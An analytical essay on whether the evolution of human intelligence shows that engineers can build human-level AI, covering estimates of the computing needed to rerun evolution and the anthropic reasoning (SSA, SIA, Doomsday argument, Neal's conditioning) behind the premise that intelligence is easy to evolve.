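He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average person. A defeater is anything that keeps people from using an ability, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build the machine. "Before long" means within centuries, so the claim is far weaker than Moravec's "short order".

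Chalmers supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution needed no intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to work much faster. He considers the objections that evolution may have had supernatural help, depended on a history too complex to reproduce, or needed an enormous amount of luck. To address these, he adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that the argument assumes evolution produced intelligence in that way.

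Adding the condition of no extraordinary luck to the first premise makes that premise harder to accept and the second one easier. Biologists have overwhelming evidence that human intelligence evolved, but much less that it evolved without such luck. Someone who suspects luck played that role will now reject the first premise instead of the second.

Chalmers claimed only that the argument makes an initial case for its conclusion, and he based his own forecast on other considerations. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and he noted that every approach to AI, including artificial evolution, had led to optimistic predictions and then disappointment.

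### From what evolution did to what engineers can do

Shulman and Bostrom split the argument in two, according to whether engineers have to imitate evolution. Their "argument from problem difficulty" leaves the method open:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is non-hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
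4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably produce it before too long.

If human-level intelligence is "non-hard" to evolve, it follows that engineers will produce it in machines before too long. "Non-hard" means that evolution reaches human-level intelligence on most planets with life, while "hard" means that it does so on only one such planet in 10^1000. The argument amounts to the claim that a search through the space of possible programs can find an intelligent one without extreme difficulty. This would be true if many small changes each brought some improvement, so that a search could keep the better version each time and build on it.

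They accept that evolution produced human intelligence and are willing to grant the fourth premise. Whether evolution was merely lucky on Earth is a large, separate question. But even if luck played no great part, what evolution produced over a billion years across a whole planet isn't evidence of how good people are at inventing things. Anyone who concludes from it that engineers can do the same must already have some confidence in engineers, based on something else.

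The argument from evolution is pointless if we are confident that AI researchers can solve even problems that would defeat blind evolution, because they would then succeed whether or not intelligence was easy to evolve.

Suppose Anna gives engineers an 80% chance of building human-level AI this century if intelligence is non-hard and a 10% chance if it is hard, and considers the two cases equally likely. Her overall estimate is 45%, and learning that intelligence is non-hard would raise it to 80%. Suppose also that Ben gives engineers a 95% chance in both cases and Clara gives them 5% in both. Nothing Ben or Clara learns about evolution will change their forecasts. Evolution is evidence about AI only for people who, like Anna, think engineers' chances depend on how hard intelligence was to evolve.

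Some link between how hard a problem was for evolution and how hard it is for engineers seems reasonable, but problems that were easy for evolution are not always easy for people. A bacterium can copy itself from simple chemicals in half an hour, but no factory can build a copy of itself from raw materials. Engineers do best when they find a substitute for what evolution did, as with wheels and propellers. For intelligence, existing AI programs now give more direct evidence of engineers' abilities than the history of animals does, so the argument from problem difficulty matters less in 2026 than it did in 2012.

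### Running evolution on a computer

The other argument that Shulman and Bostrom describe relies much less on engineers' ingenuity. It keeps the premises that evolution produced human intelligence and that doing so was non-hard, and adds that computers will soon be fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the relevant searching that natural selection did. If so, people will soon be able to evolve human-level intelligence in a machine.

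The proposed method is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a population of candidate designs and scores each one with a test called a fitness function. It discards the worst, makes new candidates by copying and combining the best ones and adding random changes, and repeats this for many generations. The programmer has to supply a good test but doesn't have to know what a good design looks like.

Snyder-Beattie and Dewey (2014), in *what is superintelligence?*, retell an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Experimenters used a genetic algorithm to design a circuit that would generate its own regular signal. The winning design was a crude radio that used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers. Blind search is attractive because it can find designs nobody would have thought of. But this one scored well without doing what the experimenters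 wanted, and a test of general intelligence would have to be much harder to cheat.

### The calculation, redone

To estimate how fast a computer would have to be, Shulman and Bostrom first decide which part of evolution to repeat. There are 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single-celled organisms alive today, but engineers needn't reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, because computers run on electricity. If the important inventions lie in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, most of the history of life can be left out. They credit this reasoning to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who wrote in 2008 that people could repeat evolution's progress with far less time and computing than evolution used, though matching its full resources was far out of reach.

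Next they count neurons instead of animals, because testing an animal's intelligence plausibly means simulating its brain as it develops, learns and thinks. They start with insects, which dominate animal life on land by weight. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they have 10^24 in total. This is meant to be a high estimate, because although an ant has 250,000 neurons and a honeybee almost a million, most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiply by ten to allow for birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons.

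Squeezing a billion years of evolution into a year of computing means running all these neurons a billion times faster than real time. The speed required is therefore

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c = 10^{34} \times c$$

where $c$ is the cost in FLOP/s of simulating one neuron at normal speed. The choice of $c$ depends on how much detail matters:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed, FLOP/s |
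|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, with realistic electrical currents | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Many electrical compartments in each neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The high end matches their inputs, but the low end is a thousand times too small. Rounding can't explain the difference. Only $c$ varies in the calculation, and it covers ten orders of magnitude, so the result should too, but their range covers thirteen. A result of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of a FLOP/s, or one operation every 17 minutes. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for simpler models twice, which would give exactly 10^31, but nothing in their explanation confirms this.

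In a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, Bostrom gives the same range, 10^31 to 10^44, as the total number of operations needed to simulate everything neurons have done in the history of life. The passage doesn't explain the low figure, and it also wrongly presents a speed as a total. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total for a one-year run should be 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51.

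Snyder-Beattie and Dewey, who both worked at Oxford, redid the book's calculation using a single figure of 10^6 operations per second for each neuron and got 10^39 operations per second. Multiplying their inputs directly gives 10^40. The results differ because they rounded a neuron's yearly total of operations down from 3 × 10^13 to 10^13. Their version therefore agrees with the table and suggests that the calculation needs no hidden factor of a thousand.

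### How long the wait would be

Shulman and Bostrom compared these speeds with the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s and concluded that even a century of Moore's law would not close the gap. Their printed low end, 10^31 FLOP/s, is 15 orders of magnitude above the K computer. At their rate of 6.7 years per order, closing that gap would take 100.5 years, so their conclusion holds by only about six months. With the corrected low end, the gap is 18 orders and would take about 120 years to close, so the mistake made their conclusion look less secure than it is.

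LineShine, the fastest machine of June 2026 at 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, is 15.7 orders of magnitude short of 10^34 FLOP/s and 25.7 short of 10^44. If top speed grows tenfold every 6.7 years, a single machine would be fast enough for the one-year run in about 2131 at the earliest and 2198 at the latest. Starting from the K computer in 2012 gives nearly the same dates, because top speed has grown at close to the assumed rate since then.

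More machines or a longer run would help a little. A thousand LineShines running for ten years would do 10^4 times as much computation as one running for a year, which would save about 27 years of waiting. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion of the book hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), Christiano estimated what a very rich project could afford. He guessed that success would be worth at least $500 billion, enough to run about 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year at a combined 10^20 FLOP/s. He assumed the project would need 10^30 to 10^40 FLOP/s, which left a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude. With the range of 10^34 to 10^44, the gap is 14 to 24 orders. He expected 35 years of hardware progress to close the gap by about five orders.

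Even so, Christiano thought the idea deserved attention. If there were a 10% chance that such a project would become affordable within 20 years, it would be one of the more abrupt ways for AI to arrive, because a company could go from nothing to human-level intelligence by spending enough money. Ajeya Cotra's later forecast includes the computing needed to repeat evolution as one of several possible requirements. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that, on that requirement alone, the chance of having enough computing reaches 50% only around 2090.

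### What a designed search could save

All of these dates assume that engineered evolution would be as wasteful as natural evolution. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers could avoid many orders of magnitude of computing, but couldn't say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. The table shows when a one-year run would become possible with each saving, if computing power starts at LineShine's level and grows tenfold every 6.7 years.

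| Orders of magnitude saved | Speed still needed, FLOP/s | One machine is fast enough by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^34 to 10^44 | 2131 to 2198 |
| 5 | 10^29 to 10^39 | 2098 to 2165 |
| 10 | 10^24 to 10^34 | 2064 to 2131 |
| 25 | 10^9 to 10^19 | the 1980s to 2031 |

The argument therefore depends on a number that nobody has estimated. The most optimistic estimate in the table looks wrong, or at least useless. It implies that a 1980s supercomputer could have evolved human-level intelligence in a year, yet researchers have since run genetic algorithms on much faster machines and not come close. Perhaps the right setup exists and nobody has found it, but finding it would then take insight, which this version of the argument assumes is unnecessary.

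Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence, which is the clearest reason that repeating evolution on computers could take less computing than the original process. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning. Much of selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Legg had proposed selecting directly for intelligence, using a series of tests that gradually get harder. In the 2014 discussion, a commenter called torekp added that a genetic algorithm can kill off most of its population in each generation and select which candidates reproduce by their test results alone, which would be ruinous for a wild species.

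A textbook calculation gives a rough idea of how much faster a breeder could be than natural selection. A gene that lets its carriers leave 0.1% more offspring takes roughly 28,000 generations to spread through a population of a million. A breeder who recognizes the gene and doubles its frequency every generation needs about 20 generations, three orders of magnitude fewer. Chance also eliminates about 499 out of 500 new mutations of this kind before they can spread, and a breeder could keep them all. Multiplying the two savings would overstate the total, because many genes can spread through a natural population at once. The breeder also needs a test that can detect a 0.1% improvement, which might take thousands of trials per candidate.

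Shorter tests could save about as much computing. The calculation includes every second of every insect's life. If a fruit fly lives 50 days and a one-minute test could measure its abilities, testing would take 72,000 times less computing. Such a short test may be realistic for reflexes, but not for an animal whose main advantage is what it learns over the years, such as a human, who would show very little intelligence if tested as a newborn.

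Some other savings are smaller than they look. Shulman and Bostrom mention that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, but many of these kill an embryo before it has much of a brain, so they add almost nothing to a total based on neurons. The calculation also already excludes bacteria, so an engineer wouldn't reduce the total further by leaving them out.

Engineers repeating evolution couldn't assume that they could skip the insects as well, even though people aren't descended from them, because they wouldn't know at the start which small branch was going to succeed. Choosing that branch in advance would use knowledge that played no part in evolution. It would also greatly reduce the estimate. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10 million humans, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, and if a population of that size were enough throughout, the requirement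 would fall by seven orders of magnitude.

In 2004, the computer scientist Eric Baum gave a reason to think that evolution's search was fairly clever. Shulman and Bostrom report his very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, and Palermo (2020) reports his figure of about 10^35 for the process that led to humans. The upper limit is probably too low if it includes microbes, since today's microbe population would produce more than 10^40 in three billion years even if it reproduced only once a year. But Baum's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. A stretch of DNA only 100 letters long has about 10^60 possible versions (4^100), and the human genome has some three billion letters. Evolution can't have tried more than a negligible fraction of the possibilities, so it must have benefited from some structure in the problem.

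This might mean that engineers can exploit the same structure, or that evolution has already made the easy efficiency gains. Baum leaned toward giving evolution credit, arguing that some of the progress relevant to AI came before nervous systems, because the way genomes are organized makes useful changes easier to find. If he is right, starting the count with the first neurons leaves out part of the work, and engineers would need a good way of encoding their designs before rerunning evolution.

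The most effective improvement so far has been to stop relying on random changes. Shulman and Bostrom noted that evolution makes no use of similarities between the effects of different mutations. Gradient descent, the method that trains modern neural networks, calculates how a small change in each of a network's adjustable numbers would affect its score. This takes about as much computing as running the network three times, whereas testing a billion such numbers one at a time would take a billion runs. The real advantage is smaller than this comparison suggests, though still large, because an evolutionary search can make progress without knowing the effect of every change. However, gradient descent needs a score that changes smoothly, and survival is all-or-nothing. Engineers who use gradient descent are also no longer repeating evolution, so its success is evidence of their ingenuity but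 little evidence that rerunning evolution would work.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

The calculation covers only brains, though animals also need bodies and an environment. In the 2014 discussion, a commenter called leplen objected that the estimate omits the computing needed to evaluate fitness, which is usually the most computationally demanding part of a genetic algorithm. This is partly unfair. Shulman and Bostrom include the brain simulations precisely because evaluating fitness would require them, but they do leave out the environment in which the brains would be tested.

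The computing this adds depends on how detailed the surroundings must be. The 10^25 neurons are equivalent to those of 10^20 fruit flies, so at a billion times normal speed, the surroundings would take 10^29 times the computing needed to simulate one fly's share in real time. With the simple neuron model, a fly's brain takes 10^8 FLOP/s, so a world that needs less than this per fly would hardly affect the total. Using the full output of a good 2025 graphics card, about 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, for each fly's surroundings would raise the total from 10^37 to nearly 6 × 10^42 FLOP/s. Simulating the world molecule by molecule would be infeasible.

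Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial environment would probably be better for evolving intelligence than a close copy of nature. It could be designed to reward abstract reasoning and general problem solving over fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. They pointed out that many AI programs already worked in simple games or in worlds made only of mathematical symbols. Another way to avoid simulating nature would be to give the candidate programs robot bodies in the real world. But real bodies can't be sped up a billionfold, so repeating important stages of evolution that way might take millions of years.

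Leplen also raised the more serious problem that nobody may know what to test for. Human intelligence perhaps grew out of competition and cooperation among people who were about equally clever, and no one has a list of puzzles that would have the same effect. If that is how it arose, the most important part of the environment was other brains, which the calculation already includes. But somebody would still have to set up conditions in which outwitting rivals leads to general intelligence, when for nearly all animals it has led only to better ways of hiding, chasing and fighting. KatjaGrace saw one advantage in selecting by test, since the developers would know how intelligent their candidates were at each stage. Another participant replied that the measure might be too vague to give them timely warning.

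### Language models as a source of mutations

In 2025 several groups succeeded with evolutionary searches in which a language model proposes the changes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced that May, keeps a collection of computer programs, prompts a model to improve some of them, runs the results through an automatic test, and adds the best to the collection. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, took 49.

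Program search guided by language models is good evidence that a search can avoid most of the waste in random mutation. A random change to a working program usually breaks it, while a language model generates changes that a programmer might try. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of trials, where its 2023 predecessor FunSearch had used millions. Each trial took more computing, however, because AlphaEvolve used larger models.

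Subtracting those three orders of magnitude from the computing needed to repeat evolution would be a mistake. AlphaEvolve improves fairly short programs for problems where a computer can check an answer quickly and exactly, and there is no comparable test for general intelligence. More importantly, its language model learned to program from code and text that people had written, so the search starts with a large amount of knowledge that exists only because human intelligence had already evolved. Engineers can use that knowledge to make their task much easier, but a search that depends on it can't show how little computing evolution would need to produce intelligence without it.

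## What our own existence can tell us about how hard intelligence is to evolve

Both versions of the evolutionary argument assume that human-level intelligence was non-hard to evolve. The obvious evidence is that it evolved on Earth. Suppose a probe lands on a randomly chosen planet with life and finds a civilization. This would be expected if intelligence appears on most such planets, but almost impossible if it appears on only one in 10^1000, so the people who sent the probe should conclude that intelligence is non-hard to evolve.

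But Earth is not a random sample of planets with life, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every newly evolved civilization will find that evolution produced its ancestors, whether civilizations arise on most planets with life or on one in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can come only from places with observers. Estimating the odds of winning a lottery by surveying only the winners would be biased in the same way.

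A long run of luck in our past doesn't settle how hard intelligence is to evolve either, because every intelligent species could list similar luck. *Observer selection effects*, from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford center that Bostrom directed, mentions a moon that stabilizes the planet, a giant neighboring planet that deflects comets, and an unlikely chemical event that produced cells.

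The selection effect has a limit, because observers have to exist somewhere. The visible universe has roughly 10^22 stars. Even if each had a living planet, a chance of 1 in 10^1000 per planet would put the odds against a single civilization at about 10^978 to one. Our existence is therefore overwhelming evidence against the extreme scenario, unless the whole universe is vastly larger than the visible part, as many cosmologists think it is. Milder scenarios don't require a larger universe. If one living planet in 10^15 produced intelligence, the visible universe alone could hold ten million civilizations.

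### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading approaches with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes alone in a numbered room and knows the setup. One of them, Dora, finds that her room is among the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

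Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), Dora should reason as if she were a random sample from all the observers in her reference class. The reference class is the set of observers she counts herself among, which here is everyone God created. If the coin landed heads, all of them are in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% are. Her room number is therefore 100 times as likely given heads as given tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%.

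The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that Dora should treat her own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things equal. Before she looks at her room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Her low room number then favors heads by 100 to one, so the two effects cancel. Shulman and Bostrom use "SIA" to mean both assumptions together.

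| Probability of heads | SSA alone | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Before Dora learns her room number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After she finds she is in rooms 1 to 10 | 100/101 | 1/2 |

The choice of reference class matters only under SSA. Suppose a hypothesis implies that there are $C$ observers in the class, and that $D$ of them are in exactly Dora's situation. The weight she should give the hypothesis is then

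$$\text{SSA: prior} \times \frac{D}{C} \qquad\qquad \text{SIA: prior} \times C \times \frac{D}{C} = \text{prior} \times D$$

$C$ drops out under SIA but not under SSA, so under SSA the choice of class can change the answer. If Dora's class contains only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, $C$ and $D$ are both ten whichever way the coin landed, and SSA also gives even odds.

Reasoning similar to SIA is uncontroversial in some ordinary cases, though SIA itself can sound like superstition. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, describes a volunteer recruited for an experiment that was equally likely to have any number of subjects from 1 to 20. A larger experiment was more likely to recruit this volunteer, so once recruited, the volunteer should consider 20 subjects 20 times as probable as one. Accepting SIA means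 treating birth like recruitment. But the volunteer was in a pool of candidates before the experiment began, and critics can reasonably ask whether Dora was in any such pool before God made her.

### What SSA leaves visible

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA also implies that our existence doesn't favor either scenario. In both scenarios, every member of that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so finding that we do too doesn't change the odds.

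The same applies to anything that intelligence requires. If no species can become intelligent without a nervous system, every intelligent species will find that its ancestors had one, even if nervous systems take extraordinary luck to evolve. The origin of life, the first complex cells, the layout of the Solar System and the laws of physics could all have depended on luck that we can't detect from our own existence.

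Traits that intelligence doesn't require are more informative. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of echolocation in bats. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets that have observers like us, and that both hypotheses start out equally likely. Our ancestors didn't need bats to echolocate, so if the trait were rare, our planet would probably lack it. Since Earth has it, common echolocation becomes 100 times as likely as rare echolocation, by the same arithmetic as Dora's room number.

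The evolution of echolocation in bats shows only that echolocation is easy to evolve on a planet that already has whatever intelligence required. Bats have ears and brains, which may depend on lucky events in the ancestry we share with them. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), support for the evolutionary premise must therefore come from details such as the abilities of animals outside our ancestry and the dates of major evolutionary steps.

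### What SIA adds

SIA supports the premise much more directly. For the same number of living planets, non-hard intelligence produces about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, so SIA makes it that many times as likely. Even if other evidence favored hard intelligence by a trillion trillion (10^24) to one, the odds would still be 10^976 to one for non-hard intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say that someone who accepts SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. They admit that some people will object to reaching such a strong conclusion on "almost a priori grounds".

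But SIA counts only observers in our situation, and their number doesn't keep rising as intelligence gets easier to evolve. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed. Suppose intelligence has the same small chance of first appearing in each year of a long-lived planet's history. Planets where it first appears at 4.5 billion years are most common if the average wait is also 4.5 billion years. With an average wait of 500 million years, such planets are about 330 times rarer, because intelligence has nearly always appeared long before then. With an average wait of 450 billion years, they are about 37 times rarer. SIA therefore favors an intermediate difficulty, far easier than odds of 1 in 10^1000.

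### The empty sky

We also see no sign of aliens. If civilizations were common, one of them might have settled Earth before people evolved, or at least made itself visible. Hanson called whatever has prevented this the "Great Filter". It might come before intelligence, if intelligence rarely evolves, or afterward, if civilizations destroy themselves or can't travel between stars.

A late obstacle allows many more civilizations to reach our stage, so SIA strongly favors it. Suppose Dora gives a late obstacle a probability of 0.1%, but thinks it would let a billion times as many civilizations reach our stage as an early one would. After applying SIA, she should favor the late obstacle by about a million to one. This supports the premise that intelligence evolves easily, but it is discouraging if the obstacle is self-destruction.

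SIA may also count against AI. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that powerful AI should be good at overcoming the barriers to interstellar travel. If the sky is empty because nobody can cross those barriers, AI that powerful is less likely. SIA would then support a premise of the evolutionary argument while casting some doubt on the consequences people hope for or fear from its conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the strength of this effect depends on how plausible the other explanations for the empty sky are.

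SIA favors a crowded universe, but the sky looks empty. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) describes this conflict as an "SIA-fueled version of the Fermi paradox", the puzzle of why we see no aliens if they should be common. The paper treats the conflict as evidence for destructive "infections", which nobody has observed but whose possibility would remove the contradiction. This is a weak reason to believe in the infections, since anyone who doubts SIA has no contradiction to remove.

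### If we might be simulated

SIA also gives us reason to doubt that the empty sky we observe is real. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, an advanced civilization could create far more people with our experiences than ever lived on planets. Bostrom's simulation argument doesn't by itself show that we are simulated, since civilizations may never run such simulations. But under SIA, even a small initial probability that we are simulated can grow to near certainty, because there would be so many more observers like us if we were. SIA would also favor the view that AI is achievable, since AI would make large simulated populations easier to produce.

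The number of simulated people depends on how much material civilizations can turn into computers. A single civilization that takes over a galaxy can run about as many simulations as a thousand that share it, so SIA gives little reason to think there are a thousand rather than one. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system without SIA counting against it.

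SIA makes the 10^1000 scenario negligible, but it doesn't show that evolution produces intelligence on most planets. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to rerun evolution on a computer. Suppose one living planet in a billion produces intelligence. Intelligence would still be common enough to fill the galaxies, but a programmer who copied evolution faithfully would need to simulate about a billion planets' worth of evolution for each success. A one-year run would then need a computer a billion times faster, which adds about 60 years to the wait at the rate of progress Shulman and Bostrom assume. The increase would be smaller if most planets fail because of something a programmer can avoid, such as a bad climate.

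### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is that it lets people settle scientific questions by reasoning alone. *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, by Bostrom and Ćirković, describes physicists who have narrowed their search to two theories that fit the evidence equally well. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely than the first.

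The story is partly a reply to the physicist Ken Olum, who accepted that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally likely, but suggested that perhaps they shouldn't. Most people would refuse to give a stranger a dollar today in return for a promise of ten tomorrow. They would also refuse if the stranger promised ten million, so they must find the larger promise much less believable. Similarly, a theory might deserve a lower prior probability the larger the universe it describes, which would cancel the effect of SIA.

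Bostrom and Ćirković answer that cosmologists show no such preference for small universes. Scientists do prefer simple theories, but they usually judge simplicity by the number of independent assumptions rather than the number of galaxies. Bostrom and Ćirković then revise the story so that both theories describe a universe of the same size, but one has a trillion times as many observers in it. The philosopher bets on the crowded universe at ten to one and loses when an experiment favors the other theory. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of being misleading, so the philosopher, still counting the trillionfold difference in observers, gives the other theory only about a one-in-a-million chance of being true and bets again.

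The second story closely resembles the dispute about evolution. Non-hard intelligence corresponds to the crowded universe, and the factor is 10^1000 instead of a trillion. The story is somewhat unfair, because the philosopher loses a bet that almost nobody in that position would lose if SIA is correct. But it does show how hard it is for someone who accepts SIA to change their mind.

Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, thinks the philosopher may be right when the theories differ only in how densely observers are spread. A real astronomical theory proposed that planets like Earth form only in a narrow region of the galaxy, perhaps 1% of it. Before anyone knows where the Sun is, SIA lowers this theory's odds by a factor of 100, because the rival theory allows 100 times as many inhabited planets. Finding that the Sun is in the special region raises the odds by the same factor,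 which makes them even again. SSA, with a reference class of all intelligent observers, doesn't lower the theory's odds at the start, so the same finding puts it 100 to one ahead.

To decide which answer is better, Neal imagines a dozen intelligent beings inside every star, including the Sun, who can exist whichever theory is true. Once the beings know that the Sun has an inhabited planet and is in the special region, they should give the theories even odds, just as finding a certain fish in an acidic lake doesn't show whether the fish also lives in other lakes. We have the same information as these beings, so it would be strange for us to reach a different conclusion.

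A defender of SSA can restore agreement by putting people and star-beings in one reference class. But then the star-beings must favor the narrow-region theory before making any observations, merely because it makes beings like them a larger share of the total. Neal's example defends SIA well when the factor is 100. For theories about the size of the universe, he finds no similar argument and reaches no clear conclusion.

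### Infinitely many observers

SIA has a more damaging problem with infinity. Suppose Dora thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers like her. SIA multiplies that probability by infinity, so she has to become certain that the universe contains infinitely many such observers.

Her argument for non-hard intelligence then stops working. If an infinite universe has infinitely many living planets, infinitely many of them produce civilizations even at a rate of 1 in 10^1000. There are then infinitely many observers like us whether or not intelligence is hard to evolve, so counting them favors neither hypothesis. To recover the factor of 10^1000, she has to compare the density of observers instead of their number, which requires an additional rule. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that both SSA and SIA need such a rule in an infinite universe.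 SIA alone therefore can't support the evolutionary premise, because it leads her to be certain that the universe is infinite, and in an infinite universe it gives no answer without that rule.

### Doomsday and the reference class

SSA has its own awkward consequence, the Doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter originated and the philosopher John Leslie developed at length. Roughly 70 billion people have been born so far. Finding oneself among the first 70 billion is 1,000 times more likely if humanity goes extinct early, after 200 billion people, than if it has a long future with 200 trillion. By this reasoning, someone who gives early extinction a 1% chance and the long future 99% should raise the chance of early extinction to 91%. SIA exactly cancels this increase, because the long future contains 1,000 times as many people.

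Neal considers the argument absurd and illustrates this with a village of 100 people in the Himalayas. The villagers learn that theirs is the highest settlement in the world, but they don't know whether the world's population is a few million or a few billion. By the same logic, they should treat living in the highest settlement as 1,000-to-one evidence for the smaller population.

The conclusion also depends on the reference class. Neal proposes counting intellectual communities instead of individuals. There were many such communities in the past, but modern communications have joined them into one, and a civilization that colonized the galaxy would probably stay in touch and remain a single community. The Doomsday argument then implies that colonization is more likely.

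The choice of reference class can change the answer even more for evolution. Suppose every living planet has 1,000 animals, and every planet with intelligence also has ten people. If intelligence evolves on all of them, people make up about 1% of the reference class. If it evolves on one in a million, they make up about one part in 100 million. Being a person therefore favors the first hypothesis by about a million to one if the class includes all animals, but favors neither hypothesis if it includes only people. So SSA can support the evolutionary premise nearly as strongly as SIA does, or not at all, depending on whether animals count.

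Bostrom has compared choosing a reference class to choosing prior probabilities, since people differ in both. Neal replies that a reference class, unlike a prior, doesn't express a belief about the world. Bostrom and Ćirković prefer to let a person's reference class change from moment to moment with their situation. The Doomsday argument then rests on assumptions that people are free to reject, so they can avoid its unwelcome conclusion. But a theory this flexible also doesn't settle whether the reference class should include animals.

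Bostrom keeps something like SSA mainly because science seems to need it. In a big enough universe, somebody makes every possible mistaken measurement, so the fact that a measurement has occurred isn't evidence by itself. It becomes evidence if you can regard yourself as a typical observer, since most observers aren't mistaken.

Neither side has persuaded the other. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković examined several arguments for SIA and found all of them flawed or inconclusive. *Alternatives to the self-indication assumption are doomed* (2024) argues that every view except SIA has to accept the Doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions, and that the presumptuous philosopher objection to SIA is unconvincing.

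### Using all of one's evidence

Neal's own proposal, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, drops both assumptions. You take everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, and ask how probable each theory makes it that someone with exactly those memories exists. You ignore the fact that this person is you. You don't need a reference class, because your memories determine which observers count.

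The method usually gives the same answers as SIA. Each planet that produces people has some tiny chance of producing one with your memories, so more such planets make your existence more likely. The method also explains how people can trust measurements without SSA, since someone with all your memories is much more likely to have made a correct measurement than a mistaken one.

Neal's method works only if the universe is too small to contain duplicates of you. He estimates that a duplicate becomes likely only in a universe with roughly 10^30,000,000,000 observers. A universe with 10^1000 living planets would be large enough for hard intelligence to evolve somewhere, but far too small to make a duplicate likely, so there his method also favors non-hard intelligence by a factor of about 10^1000. In an infinite universe, someone with your memories exists whether or not intelligence is hard to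 evolve, so the method supports neither scenario. Neal recommends ignoring infinity for now and hopes that the problem will turn out not to matter.

Neal also calculated how the empty sky limits the effect. Let $p$ be the chance that someone with your memories evolves if no aliens interfere. The same factors that raise $p$ make other civilizations more common. Let $fpV$ be the expected number of them that would have prevented your existence or made themselves known to you, where $f$ reflects how far civilizations spread and $V$ how many places they could have come from. The chance that someone with your memories exists is then

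$$p \, e^{-fpV}$$

Your existence is most likely when $fpV = 1$, meaning that on average one civilization would have interfered. If intelligence were easier to evolve than that, your existence would be less likely.

The limit has a large effect on any single step of evolution. In one of Neal's examples, a step such as the evolution of multicellular life has an average chance of 11.1% before you consider your own existence. Once you do, the average rises to 13.7% if there is no interference, but stays at 11.1% if there is a good deal of it ($V = 10$). Under Neal's method, your existence is strong evidence against any step being nearly impossible, but it may be almost no evidence about whether a particular step, such as the growth of the human brain, was fairly easy or fairly hard.

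### Whitmire's old evidence

In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Daniel Whitmire (2025) rejects the idea that a selection effect makes our existence uninformative. He is replying to Carter's argument about the origin of life, which is separate from Carter's argument about the timing of intelligence. Carter reasoned that, given that we exist, the probability of life on Earth is 1 whether life starts easily or not, so its presence isn't evidence for either view.

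Whitmire considers this a case of the problem of old evidence, the puzzle of how already known facts can support a theory. If a coin lands heads three times, the result is certain once you have seen it, but it still counts against the coin being fair, because what matters is how likely three heads were before the tosses. Whitmire says we should likewise ask how likely life on Earth was before it began.

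The calculation considers only two possibilities, that life typically takes much less time to start than a planet stays habitable, or much more. It leaves out similar times because chemistry determines the first period, the Sun mostly determines the second, and unrelated periods rarely match. For instance, only 38 of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives are between a tenth of a year and ten years. The chance of life appearing on Earth was close to 1 if life starts quickly, and Whitmire puts it below 1/10 if life starts slowly. If the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, the probability that life starts quickly is at least 1/(1 + 1/10), or about 91%.

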